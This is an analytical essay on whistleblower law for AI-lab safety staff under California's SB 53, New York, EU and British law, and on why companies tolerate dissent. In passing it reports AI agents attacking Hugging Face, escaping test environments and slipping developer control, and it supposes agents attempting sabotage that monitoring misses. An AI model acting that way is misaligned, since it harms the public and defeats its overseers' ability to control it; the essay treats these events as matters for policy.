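Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has built "a relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture", and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he also credits it with sometimes doing the right thing at substantial sacrifice. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tensions over its stock-market listing and a bitter split with the safety movement that helped create the company. Both describe the company's general character. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's safety staff delay a launch that Amodei wanted to have evidence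 that warnings change decisions there.

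## What does the law protect?

The signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were legal. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, also has this limit. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say it is unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face, and had warned a government body.

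Lawmakers can protect reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. They can also make the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does some of both.

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

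Those duties also help employees who don't work on safety. For example, a recruiter who sees a large developer ignore its published framework can now report a violation under the general law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right.

SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers fewer people. It applies to "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An alignment researcher or a model tester probably qualifies, but a pretraining engineer such as Jacob Coxon probably doesn't, no matter how much he has seen. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

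A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which has a demanding definition. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

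- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Sayidali and colleagues object that the threshold is too high. They don't mention that an employee who reports a broken rule doesn't have to meet it. But SB 53 doesn't protect someone who finds a danger below the threshold and no broken rule. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it wouldn't help a researcher who objects to how the Pentagon lawfully uses a model.

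The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, isn't on that list. The general law would protect an employee who reported a violation there, but the attorney general is the safer recipient for a report of a danger that breaks no law.

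Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action it has taken in response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except those the report accuses. This is better than a hotline whose reports might never reach the board, but the directors don't have to act on what they read.

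In court, the employee must first show that retaliation for a protected report was probably a contributing factor in what happened to her, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. That is a much higher standard than "more likely than not", and it helps an employee whose former employer holds nearly all the records.

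A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company may have to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins, but SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Its $1 million penalty applies to breaches of the transparency rules, not to retaliation.

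SB 53 gives the 2024 signers part of what they asked for. Safety staff can now report concerns to the board anonymously and to the government under legal protection. The law doesn't protect public criticism or disclosure to reporters or independent expert bodies, though the signers wanted some form of protection for all three.

### If Ines tells an outside evaluator

Suppose Halden, the invented company, is a large frontier developer in California. Ines sends an outside evaluator her test results, which show that Halden's monitoring software misses one sabotage attempt in five. Halden fires her for mishandling confidential information.

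Ines tests safeguards for a living, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. Her belief is harder to assess. She must connect the software's failure to catch one attempt in five to a possible catastrophe, for example because the agents can reach systems that control a power grid. Her case is easier if Halden's published framework promises that the software catches 95% of attempts, because then she can point to a violation.

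She loses because she sent the file to an outside evaluator. The current Labor Code section, as published by FindLaw, does not include outside evaluators in its list of recipients, whether or not the company hired them. If she had sent the same file to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, she would have a good argument that she had told a federal authority.

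Ines still has one promising claim, because she had earlier posted the finding in a memo that all staff, including her managers, could read. That memo was probably a protected report. If she can show that the memo contributed to her dismissal, Halden must prove that it would have dismissed her for contacting the evaluator even without the memo.

The decision would then depend on facts such as these:

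- when managers read the memo, and what they wrote to each other about it;
- what Halden's framework promised about monitoring;
- which results Ines sent, and whether company policy or the evaluator's contract allowed it;
- what Halden did to other employees who shared similar information without having criticised anything.

She has no protection if she volunteers the truth to the evaluator, but she could rely on the general law if Halden had told her to give a false figure and she had refused. That law protects people who refuse to take part in illegal acts, and SB 53 probably makes such a lie illegal if it concerns catastrophic risk.

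The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 would struggle to claim legal protection if the company's real complaint was that they talked to outside safety groups. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that they probably wouldn't qualify for protection as whistleblowers. She quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who knew of no law protecting disclosure to external safety organisations. A claim might still succeed if one of them had first raised a protected concern with a manager and could link that concern to the dismissal.

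### The case for confidentiality

Bullock added that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected. Companies have good reasons to agree. A test report may describe an unfixed security hole or a training method that a competitor could copy. Logs of a model's behaviour may contain customers' private conversations. A well-meaning employee can misjudge which details are sensitive, and the company can't undo the disclosure.

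California's SB 53 lets sensitive information reach the government while keeping it from the public. Employees' reports under the law are exempt from public-records requests, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government. Companies can black out sensitive passages in the documents they publish, but they must describe why and keep the full version for five years. Federal law also gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that aren't suspected of breaking any law.

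This compromise protects secrets fairly well, but it is less good at getting a warning to someone who can understand it. Ines might have to explain to lawyers in an attorney general's office what a coding agent is before she can describe the sabotage. An evaluator such as METR would understand her at once. Lawmakers could protect reports to a short list of approved evaluators who have promised confidentiality and can store data securely. A company would find it hard to object to an evaluator that already has access to its models.

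Industry groups resisted even the present law. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups as opposed unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. Those positions concerned the whole bill, so they don't show what each group thought of the employee protections.

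### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's general employment law already protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Illinois's general whistleblower law has had similar wording since 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states. Both laws cover employees outside safety teams, and neither requires a threat to 50 people or a billion dollars.

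New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, appears to add no employee protection of its own. But it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so more of the conduct that worries employees will be illegal as well as dangerous. Illinois's SB 315 mainly covers frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and an employee there would probably do better to rely on the general law.

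Many frontier AI staff work in California, though, and can't simply rely on New York's law. A federal law would cover them all. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it would bar companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.

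Congress doesn't appear to have passed either version. Sayidali and colleagues praise both but argue that gaps remain. Koch, one of the three, has campaigned for AI whistleblowers for years, so their support for stronger protection is unsurprising, but readers can easily check their comparison of the legal standards against the texts.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a third proposal, the Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would override state AI laws for three years, and it includes whistleblower protections. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so safety staff in California could lose a state right while gaining a federal one. Whether this would leave them better protected depends on the final wording.

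### The European Union and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It covers current and former workers, contractors and job applicants who learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to think the information was true. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did.

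The directive is about breaches of law, but it may not have the same gap as California's general law. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. A company that knows of such a risk and does little about it may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee can report that.

Staff can report directly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the sender is. Until August 2026, people reporting breaches of the AI Act had to rely mostly on anonymity for protection.

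The directive can also protect a worker who goes public if she reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public. If Ines worked in Halden's Paris office, she might eventually be safe talking to a newspaper. A private email to an evaluator probably wouldn't be protected, because it is neither an official report nor a public disclosure.

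Britain is outside the EU, but its whistleblower law matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. The law covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not the danger is illegal. In limited circumstances it also protects disclosure to people other than the employer and regulators, for example when the worker has already told the employer and the choice of recipient is reasonable. Choosing an evaluator that keeps information confidential would be much easier to defend as reasonable than choosing a reporter. The DeepMind engineer who handed out flyers is bringing the whistleblowing part of his tribunal claim under this law.

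| Law | Covers dangers that are legal? | Protects telling an evaluator? | Protects telling the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Only catastrophic risks, and only for safety staff | No | No |
| New York and Illinois, general laws | Yes, if substantial and specific | No | No |
| EU directive | No, but the AI Act makes many dangers illegal | Probably not | Under strict conditions |
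| Britain | Yes, if someone's health or safety is at risk | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Employees who work in one country for a company based in another may not know which row applies to them. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but a European court may not be able to get her job back.

### Contracts that forbid people to speak

Several laws limit how companies can use confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses. SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce a contract that stops covered employees from making the reports the law protects. In Britain, a contract term is void if it would prevent a protected disclosure, so DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism can't block such a disclosure.

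The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit papers relied on an SEC rule that forbids anyone to "impede" a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law. Companies can break the rule by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and the SEC has applied it to private companies as well as listed ones. But an unsafe model isn't in itself a securities violation, so an employee would need to argue, for example, that the company had misled investors about its safety.

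California also restricts agreements that stop employees from discussing illegal conduct at work. Employers must give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about an exit agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines in 2024 would normally have met that requirement, which suggests that the requirement is weak.

US labour law covers more ordinary criticism. It protects employees who act together over their working conditions. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, ruled that an employer had broken the law by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board also made it easier to challenge workplace rules that discourage such activity. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the board no longer treats rules requiring secrecy about internal investigations as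 always lawful. That could matter to people a company has questioned about a leak.

US labour law offers uncertain protection for safety dissent. It excludes supervisors, which probably leaves out the people who lead safety teams, and it covers only protests about employees' own working conditions. Researchers who protest together that fear of dismissal makes their jobs impossible have a fair argument that they are protected. Researchers who protest that AI may kill everyone have a weaker one, because they are objecting to a danger to everyone rather than to their working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board's rulings also tend to change when a new president appoints its members.

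Even together, these laws don't give a safety researcher a general right to criticise her employer. They would stop a company from using OpenAI's old exit agreement against someone who reported a crime to the authorities, but they might not stop it from doing the same to a former team leader who called the company reckless on a podcast.

### Enforcement so far

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He announced it the next day, the same day that news of the three dismissals broke. The subpoena was part of an investigation, begun in September, of the Hugging Face attack. It sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed, according to Duball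 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Neither account suggests that Bonta asked how the company treats employees who raise concerns.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws that are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, failed to follow its own policies, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. None of the allegations in the complaint's introduction concerns retaliation.

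Employees do appear there, in a warning Bonta quotes from current and former OpenAI staff about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, an employee who knows what OpenAI left out could be very useful to him, and SB 53 lets safety staff tell him about a violation or a catastrophic danger without asking the company first.

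No court appears to have decided a retaliation case under SB 53, so nobody knows how judges will interpret "responsible for" or "catastrophic risk". It is also hard to tell whether anyone has made a report under the law, since reports are confidential. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the employee reports his office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that companies are behaving well, that staff don't trust the law, or that few staff know it exists.

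## Why do companies allow dissent, and when might they stop?

No American law gives safety researchers a general right to criticise their employer, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have punished much of what their staff said in public in 2026. They mostly didn't, perhaps because their leaders share the staff's concerns. The companies may also fear losing researchers who are hard to replace, want to look open to recruits and customers, or find that staff warnings help them get the regulation they want. A company can have all four motives, but each would weaken under different conditions.

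### Leaders who sound like their critics

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in which leading developers could check that their rivals had stopped or slowed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company argued that if only some companies slowed, the "least cautious" would catch up.

The company's chief executive went further on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in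 democracies to agree on limits with their governments' help, and wanted those governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals backed Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose support surprised many people who follow AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

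So a researcher at one of these companies who says that AI may kill everyone and that its development should slow down is broadly agreeing with her boss. She disagrees with Amodei if she wants development to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". If a current employee campaigned for a halt that included Anthropic, outsiders would learn more about its tolerance of dissent from the company's response than they have from its response to Evan Hubinger.

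### Is the worry genuine?

The blogger Scott Alexander has made the best-known case that it is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) addresses three cynical theories about the companies' warnings: that they advertise the product's power, that they distract from the harm AI already does, and that they help bring about *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Alexander calls all three "clearly false".

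Alexander argued first that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. He also pointed to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and to people who had left the companies. His example of Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, was out of date, because Christiano had joined its board a month before Alexander wrote.

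Alexander's second argument was that the leaders worried about AI's dangers before they had anything to sell. In October 2013 Amodei joined a long strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in tech. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety instead of racing.

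Alexander's last argument was that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and telling customers and politicians that a product may kill them is certainly a strange way to sell it.

The past evidence is strong for Amodei and weaker for Altman. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he told an interviewer that he didn't think humanity would go extinct. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown. He may have had good reasons for each change, since AI changed a great deal over those years. But an employee who relies on his sympathy for her worries has some reason to wonder how long it will last.

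Alexander's case is also about whether the warnings are sincere, and a dissenter needs to know more than that. A chief executive can sincerely fear AI and still believe the world is safest if his own careful company stays ahead. He would then have what he considers a noble reason to silence an employee whose disclosure might slow the company down.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also doubts that money explains the companies' behaviour, but he finds their sincerity alarming. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. He offered the guess that their leaders and many of their staff see themselves as prophets of a technology that will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, staff may be free to say they fear the technology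 because that fear is part of a belief they share with their leaders.

### A dissenter who became a chief executive

Amodei once led the safety side of an argument inside OpenAI. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who presented executives with a plan for a coalition of AI labs that could avert a "catastrophic" arms race. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Alexander writes that Amodei's faction usually lost such arguments. Amodei eventually left and co-founded Anthropic.

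The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An unhappy member of an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people complain for longer before they leave. Amodei used voice for several years and then exit. That history may make him more patient with dissenters than most chief executives are. He also knows that a frustrated dissenter can start a competitor.

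### Researchers who are hard to replace

A company may tolerate critics simply because it can't risk losing them. A venture capitalist made this case in early 2025 in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, writing that AI researchers "may be the most powerful workforce in modern history". One accomplished technologist had told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He said that the number had since grown, but that standout researchers still received $5 million a year or more, and that losing staff could be fatal to an AI company in a way that it wouldn't be to most tech firms.

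Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice help explain why employees' ability to leave should protect dissent. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could easily leave and the company would suffer. Alex Turner reasoned this way at Google DeepMind when he aimed his petition at Jeff Dean.

But scarcity protects some employees more than others. The rarest skills are in building models, while many dissenters work on testing them or writing the rules for their use. OpenAI dismissed three well-regarded safety researchers in autumn 2026 and evidently thought it could manage without them, though the company and the researchers disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. The venture capitalist also conceded that a single employee probably can't stop a release, and that when people resign in frustration, others replace them.

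### The revolt of November 2023

The most dramatic use of staff power at a frontier developer was the campaign to reinstate Altman at OpenAI, which had little to do with safety dissent. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had jobs for all of them, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had just voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

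The staff who signed weren't opposing safety. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The signers also complained, fairly, that the board had never shown them evidence for its decision.

Still, OpenAI's non-profit board existed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and to do that it needed the power to dismiss the chief executive. The staff showed that the board could not use that power without their consent. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion, and the sale would have failed if the company had collapsed. The Superalignment team also lost its most influential defender.

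Brookings lists the revolt alongside staff protests against military contracts and requests for whistleblower protection, as signs of the same employee power. Employees did use the same power in each case, but for very different ends. A company that is afraid of its staff will listen to whatever most of them want, and colleagues who want the next launch to go ahead and the shares to rise may outnumber the safety dissenters.

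### Recruits and reputation

Good conduct can help a company hire, according to Amodei. He wrote in November that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

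He doesn't say that tolerating critics is one of the practices, but events are consistent with that. Anthropic began dropping its routine non-disparagement clauses nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff about theirs. After Sofia Liguori campaigned against Google's lifetime ban on criticism, the company said it would ease its terms for new employees. In both cases there was also embarrassing press coverage, so competition for recruits may not have been the main cause.

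Even a cynical company has a reason not to fire a well-known critic, because doing so could hurt its reputation. If Anthropic had fired Hubinger for agreeing with Coxon, the firing would have been a bigger story than the post. But this gives much less protection to a tester whom nobody outside the company has heard of.

### Warnings that help to get a law passed

An Associated Press article from late September, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), suggested that the companies stood to gain from frightening people ahead of the midterm elections and stock-market listings. According to the experts, analysts and former government evaluators interviewed, the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. The companies had also treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

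Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that the warnings leave out dangers that exist today, such as military AI that is "already used to kill people". She said the discussion had moved back to existential risk, and that Silicon Valley is more comfortable talking about unproven threats. A shorter version, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook. He thinks the largest companies are building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason".

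An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Shoker's and Rolfes's arguments don't depend on the fear being fake. A company can be frightened of AI and also notice that fear is useful, so Alexander could be right that the leaders are sincere and Rolfes right about who will profit. Dave Karpf makes a similar allowance in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), his reply to Amodei's essay. He agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Anthropic would keep its lead if every company slowed down equally.

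The proposals give the capture theory mixed support. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three leaders' proposals. Amodei favoured a federal agency that could block a model's release, Hassabis an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman an American-led international forum that would certify companies. All three wanted rules only for the most powerful models, so a small start-up with a modest model would be exempt. But the big developers already had the lawyers and security teams that such rules would require. Closed-model companies would also gain from closer scrutiny of models that anyone can download, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

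Politics made the strategy risky, at least in September. President Trump was calling talk of danger to humanity a "HOAX", and David Sacks, an investor who advises him, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". That is a reasonable test, though Amodei could answer that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic partly passed the test on 30 November, when it announced a pause on releasing new advanced models.

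Staff warnings are useful here because politicians believe employees more readily than executives. Rozen reported for Reuters that lawmakers reacted more broadly to Coxon than to earlier statements from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. If the capture theory is right, a company should welcome an employee who says that AI needs a regulator, and be much less happy with one who says that the company's preferred bill is too weak. No employee at these companies is known to have publicly said the latter, so this prediction hasn't been tested.

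Each motive suggests a different point at which tolerance might end.

| Why a company allows dissent | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Its leaders share the worry | New leaders, or criticism of a decision the present ones are proud of |
| Researchers are hard to replace | A larger supply of researchers, or AI that does their work |
| Openness attracts recruits and customers | Recruits and customers who stop caring, or a critic too obscure for them to notice |
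| Warnings help it get the regulation it wants | A law that satisfies the company, or staff who support a stricter one |

### Permission can be withdrawn

Companies can withdraw concessions they have made to staff. In 2025 Google removed the ban on AI for weapons that it had adopted after the Project Maven protests, and no employee had a contractual right to stop it. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak lost his job about three weeks after writing that he was very happy to be allowed to criticise the company. He and OpenAI disagree about why he lost it.

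Tolerance of dissent can be valuable even though a company could withdraw it, just as a salary is valuable even though an employer could stop paying it. The value of that tolerance depends on how difficult or damaging it would be for the company to change its mind. A company would be embarrassed to lose a reputation for openness, and some steps are harder to undo than others. OpenAI can't easily bind its former employees again to the promises of silence it released them from in 2024, and California's reporting rules will stay in force whoever runs Anthropic.

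Embedded evaluators could also help, because they would notice if staff stopped talking to them. Anthropic has invited some in and begun working with them, but it can ask them to leave because no law yet requires their presence.

### Most of the tolerated dissent is cheap

The companies have mostly tolerated statements that do them little harm or that match what their leaders say. A worked example with invented numbers shows how little an outsider should conclude from this tolerance.

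Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is committed to tolerance, meaning that it would allow dissent even when this does it some harm. Otherwise it is opportunistic, and allows dissent when this suits it. Suppose also that committed companies allow dissent that does them little harm 95% of the time, and opportunistic ones 80% of the time. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 95 committed and 80 opportunistic ones would allow it. Seeing the company allow such dissent would therefore raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to 54%, because 95 of the 175 companies that allow it are committed.

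Tolerance of dissent that hurts the company distinguishes committed companies from opportunistic ones much better. Suppose there are 100 companies of each kind, and 80 of the committed ones allow such dissent but only 20 of the opportunistic ones do. Then 80% of the companies that allow it are committed.

| What the outsider sees | Committed companies | Opportunistic companies | New estimate that the company is committed |
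|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap dissent allowed | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Costly dissent allowed | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Costly dissent punished | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Cheap dissent punished | 5% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, punishing a mild critic is as bad a sign as punishing a damaging one, because even opportunistic companies rarely punish mild critics.

Ten independent cases of a company allowing dissent that is easy to tolerate would raise the estimate to about 85%. But cases at one company are rarely independent, since a single decision by its leaders can explain them all, so each additional case adds less evidence than an independent one would. For example, hundreds of Anthropic employees signed the July letter, but Amodei signed it too, so their signatures are closer to one observation than to hundreds.

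A disputed case should change an outsider's estimate less than a clear one. Suppose the outsider thinks a dismissal is equally likely to have been punishment for costly dissent or unrelated to it. Punishment would lower the estimate from 50% to 20%, and an unrelated dismissal would leave it at 50%, so the outsider should take the average, 35%.

In practice, it is hard to tell how much dissent harms a company. About ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Hubinger wrote that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. If investors dislike hearing that, Anthropic left him alone even though his post was fairly damaging. If Rolfes is right that cautious talk attracts investors, the post may have helped the company. Amodei also publicly accepted most of the danger Hubinger described, though not until a few days after the post.

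The companies' defenders can also say that leaders and staff would agree in a healthy company, and that employees who spend years persuading their chief executive to slow down shouldn't have their success held against them. This is a good answer. It means that dissent that is easy for a company to tolerate isn't a sign of bad faith, and is only weak evidence for or against trusting the company's tolerance.

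### The dissenters whom outsiders never hear

Outsiders see dissent only from people who joined a company, stayed and spoke up. Hirschman noticed that the members who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and that those who remain complain less effectively without them. OpenAI's safety staff have followed this pattern since 2024, when several of the most worried began leaving for Anthropic.

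Hiring can have the same effect. The venture capitalist writing for Brookings mentioned an urge at some AI companies to hire only "true believers", who would be less critical. This can happen without a policy. If interviewers at Halden, the invented company, like candidates who seem excited about the product, they will turn away some anxious ones and believe they are judging enthusiasm. Worried researchers may also decide not to apply.

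Companies can also punish critics in ways that no outsider would hear about. Halden could keep Ines on full pay after her podcast but decline her next three requests to give interviews and stop inviting her to launch meetings, and she would still count as a critic who kept her job.

Hirschman also described how the Johnson administration neutralised officials who doubted the Vietnam War by being nice to them. These officials became known as the official doubters. Their colleagues listened politely, felt that they had considered both sides, and discounted the objections because they were predictable. Turner's experience at Google was similar, since colleagues praised his proposal and the company signed with the Pentagon anyway.

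No amount of open dissent can disprove arguments about invisible dissenters, because a sceptic can dismiss frequent dissent as a show put on by the company and treat rare dissent as a sign that it has frightened its staff. Sceptics should therefore say what evidence would change their minds. Anonymous staff surveys would be useful, as would asking people why they turned down job offers. Selection can also bring in people who are likely to dissent, since Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI.

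### Shareholders

Within one fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings about the speed of AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

A stock market listing makes it riskier for a company to let employees speak candidly. Once shares trade, a researcher's remark can move the price the same day, and shareholders may sue if they think the company hid the problem she described. Lawyers then have a reason to check what employees say. Berkowitz reports that Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Altman seemed to accept that going public and safety work get in each other's way, though a nervous stock market would have been another reason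 to wait.

But a stock market listing helps dissenters in some ways. A listed company has to tell investors about its main risks and can face lawsuits if it misleads them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Staff who can sell their shares on the open market also depend less on the company's goodwill than staff waiting for the next tender offer.

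Rolfes's theory implies that investors like a company to sound careful. They would presumably be less pleased to hear that a particular model had failed a particular test, so a stock market listing is most likely to discourage statements of that kind. Anthropic has been listed for less than three weeks, so there is almost no evidence yet. Google, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years, and Google had far fewer named signers for its size in July than Anthropic or OpenAI. That is consistent with a listing discouraging dissent, but Google differs from the other two in so many ways that the comparison proves little.

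### When AI does more of the research

If companies tolerate critics because researchers are scarce, they will have less reason to tolerate them when AI can do the research. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI worked because the company could barely have functioned without its staff. If AI agents did most of Halden's research, half its researchers could walk out and the next model might be only a month late.

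This could weaken much of the protection that staff have today, including staff whose work has nothing to do with safety. Companies would also have less reason to tolerate dissent for the sake of recruitment, since a company that needs few recruits needn't worry much about what they think of it.

Automation doesn't seem to have made AI companies' employees dispensable yet. OpenAI still pays its staff far more than a company pays people it could easily do without. The few who remain at an automated company might also become more important, because somebody has to check what thousands of agents are doing, and an employee who understands that would be hard to replace. A disclosure also needs only one person, whereas a strike needs hundreds. But with fewer employees, there would be fewer potential witnesses, and managers could more easily work out who had talked.

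### What happened to whistleblowers in other industries

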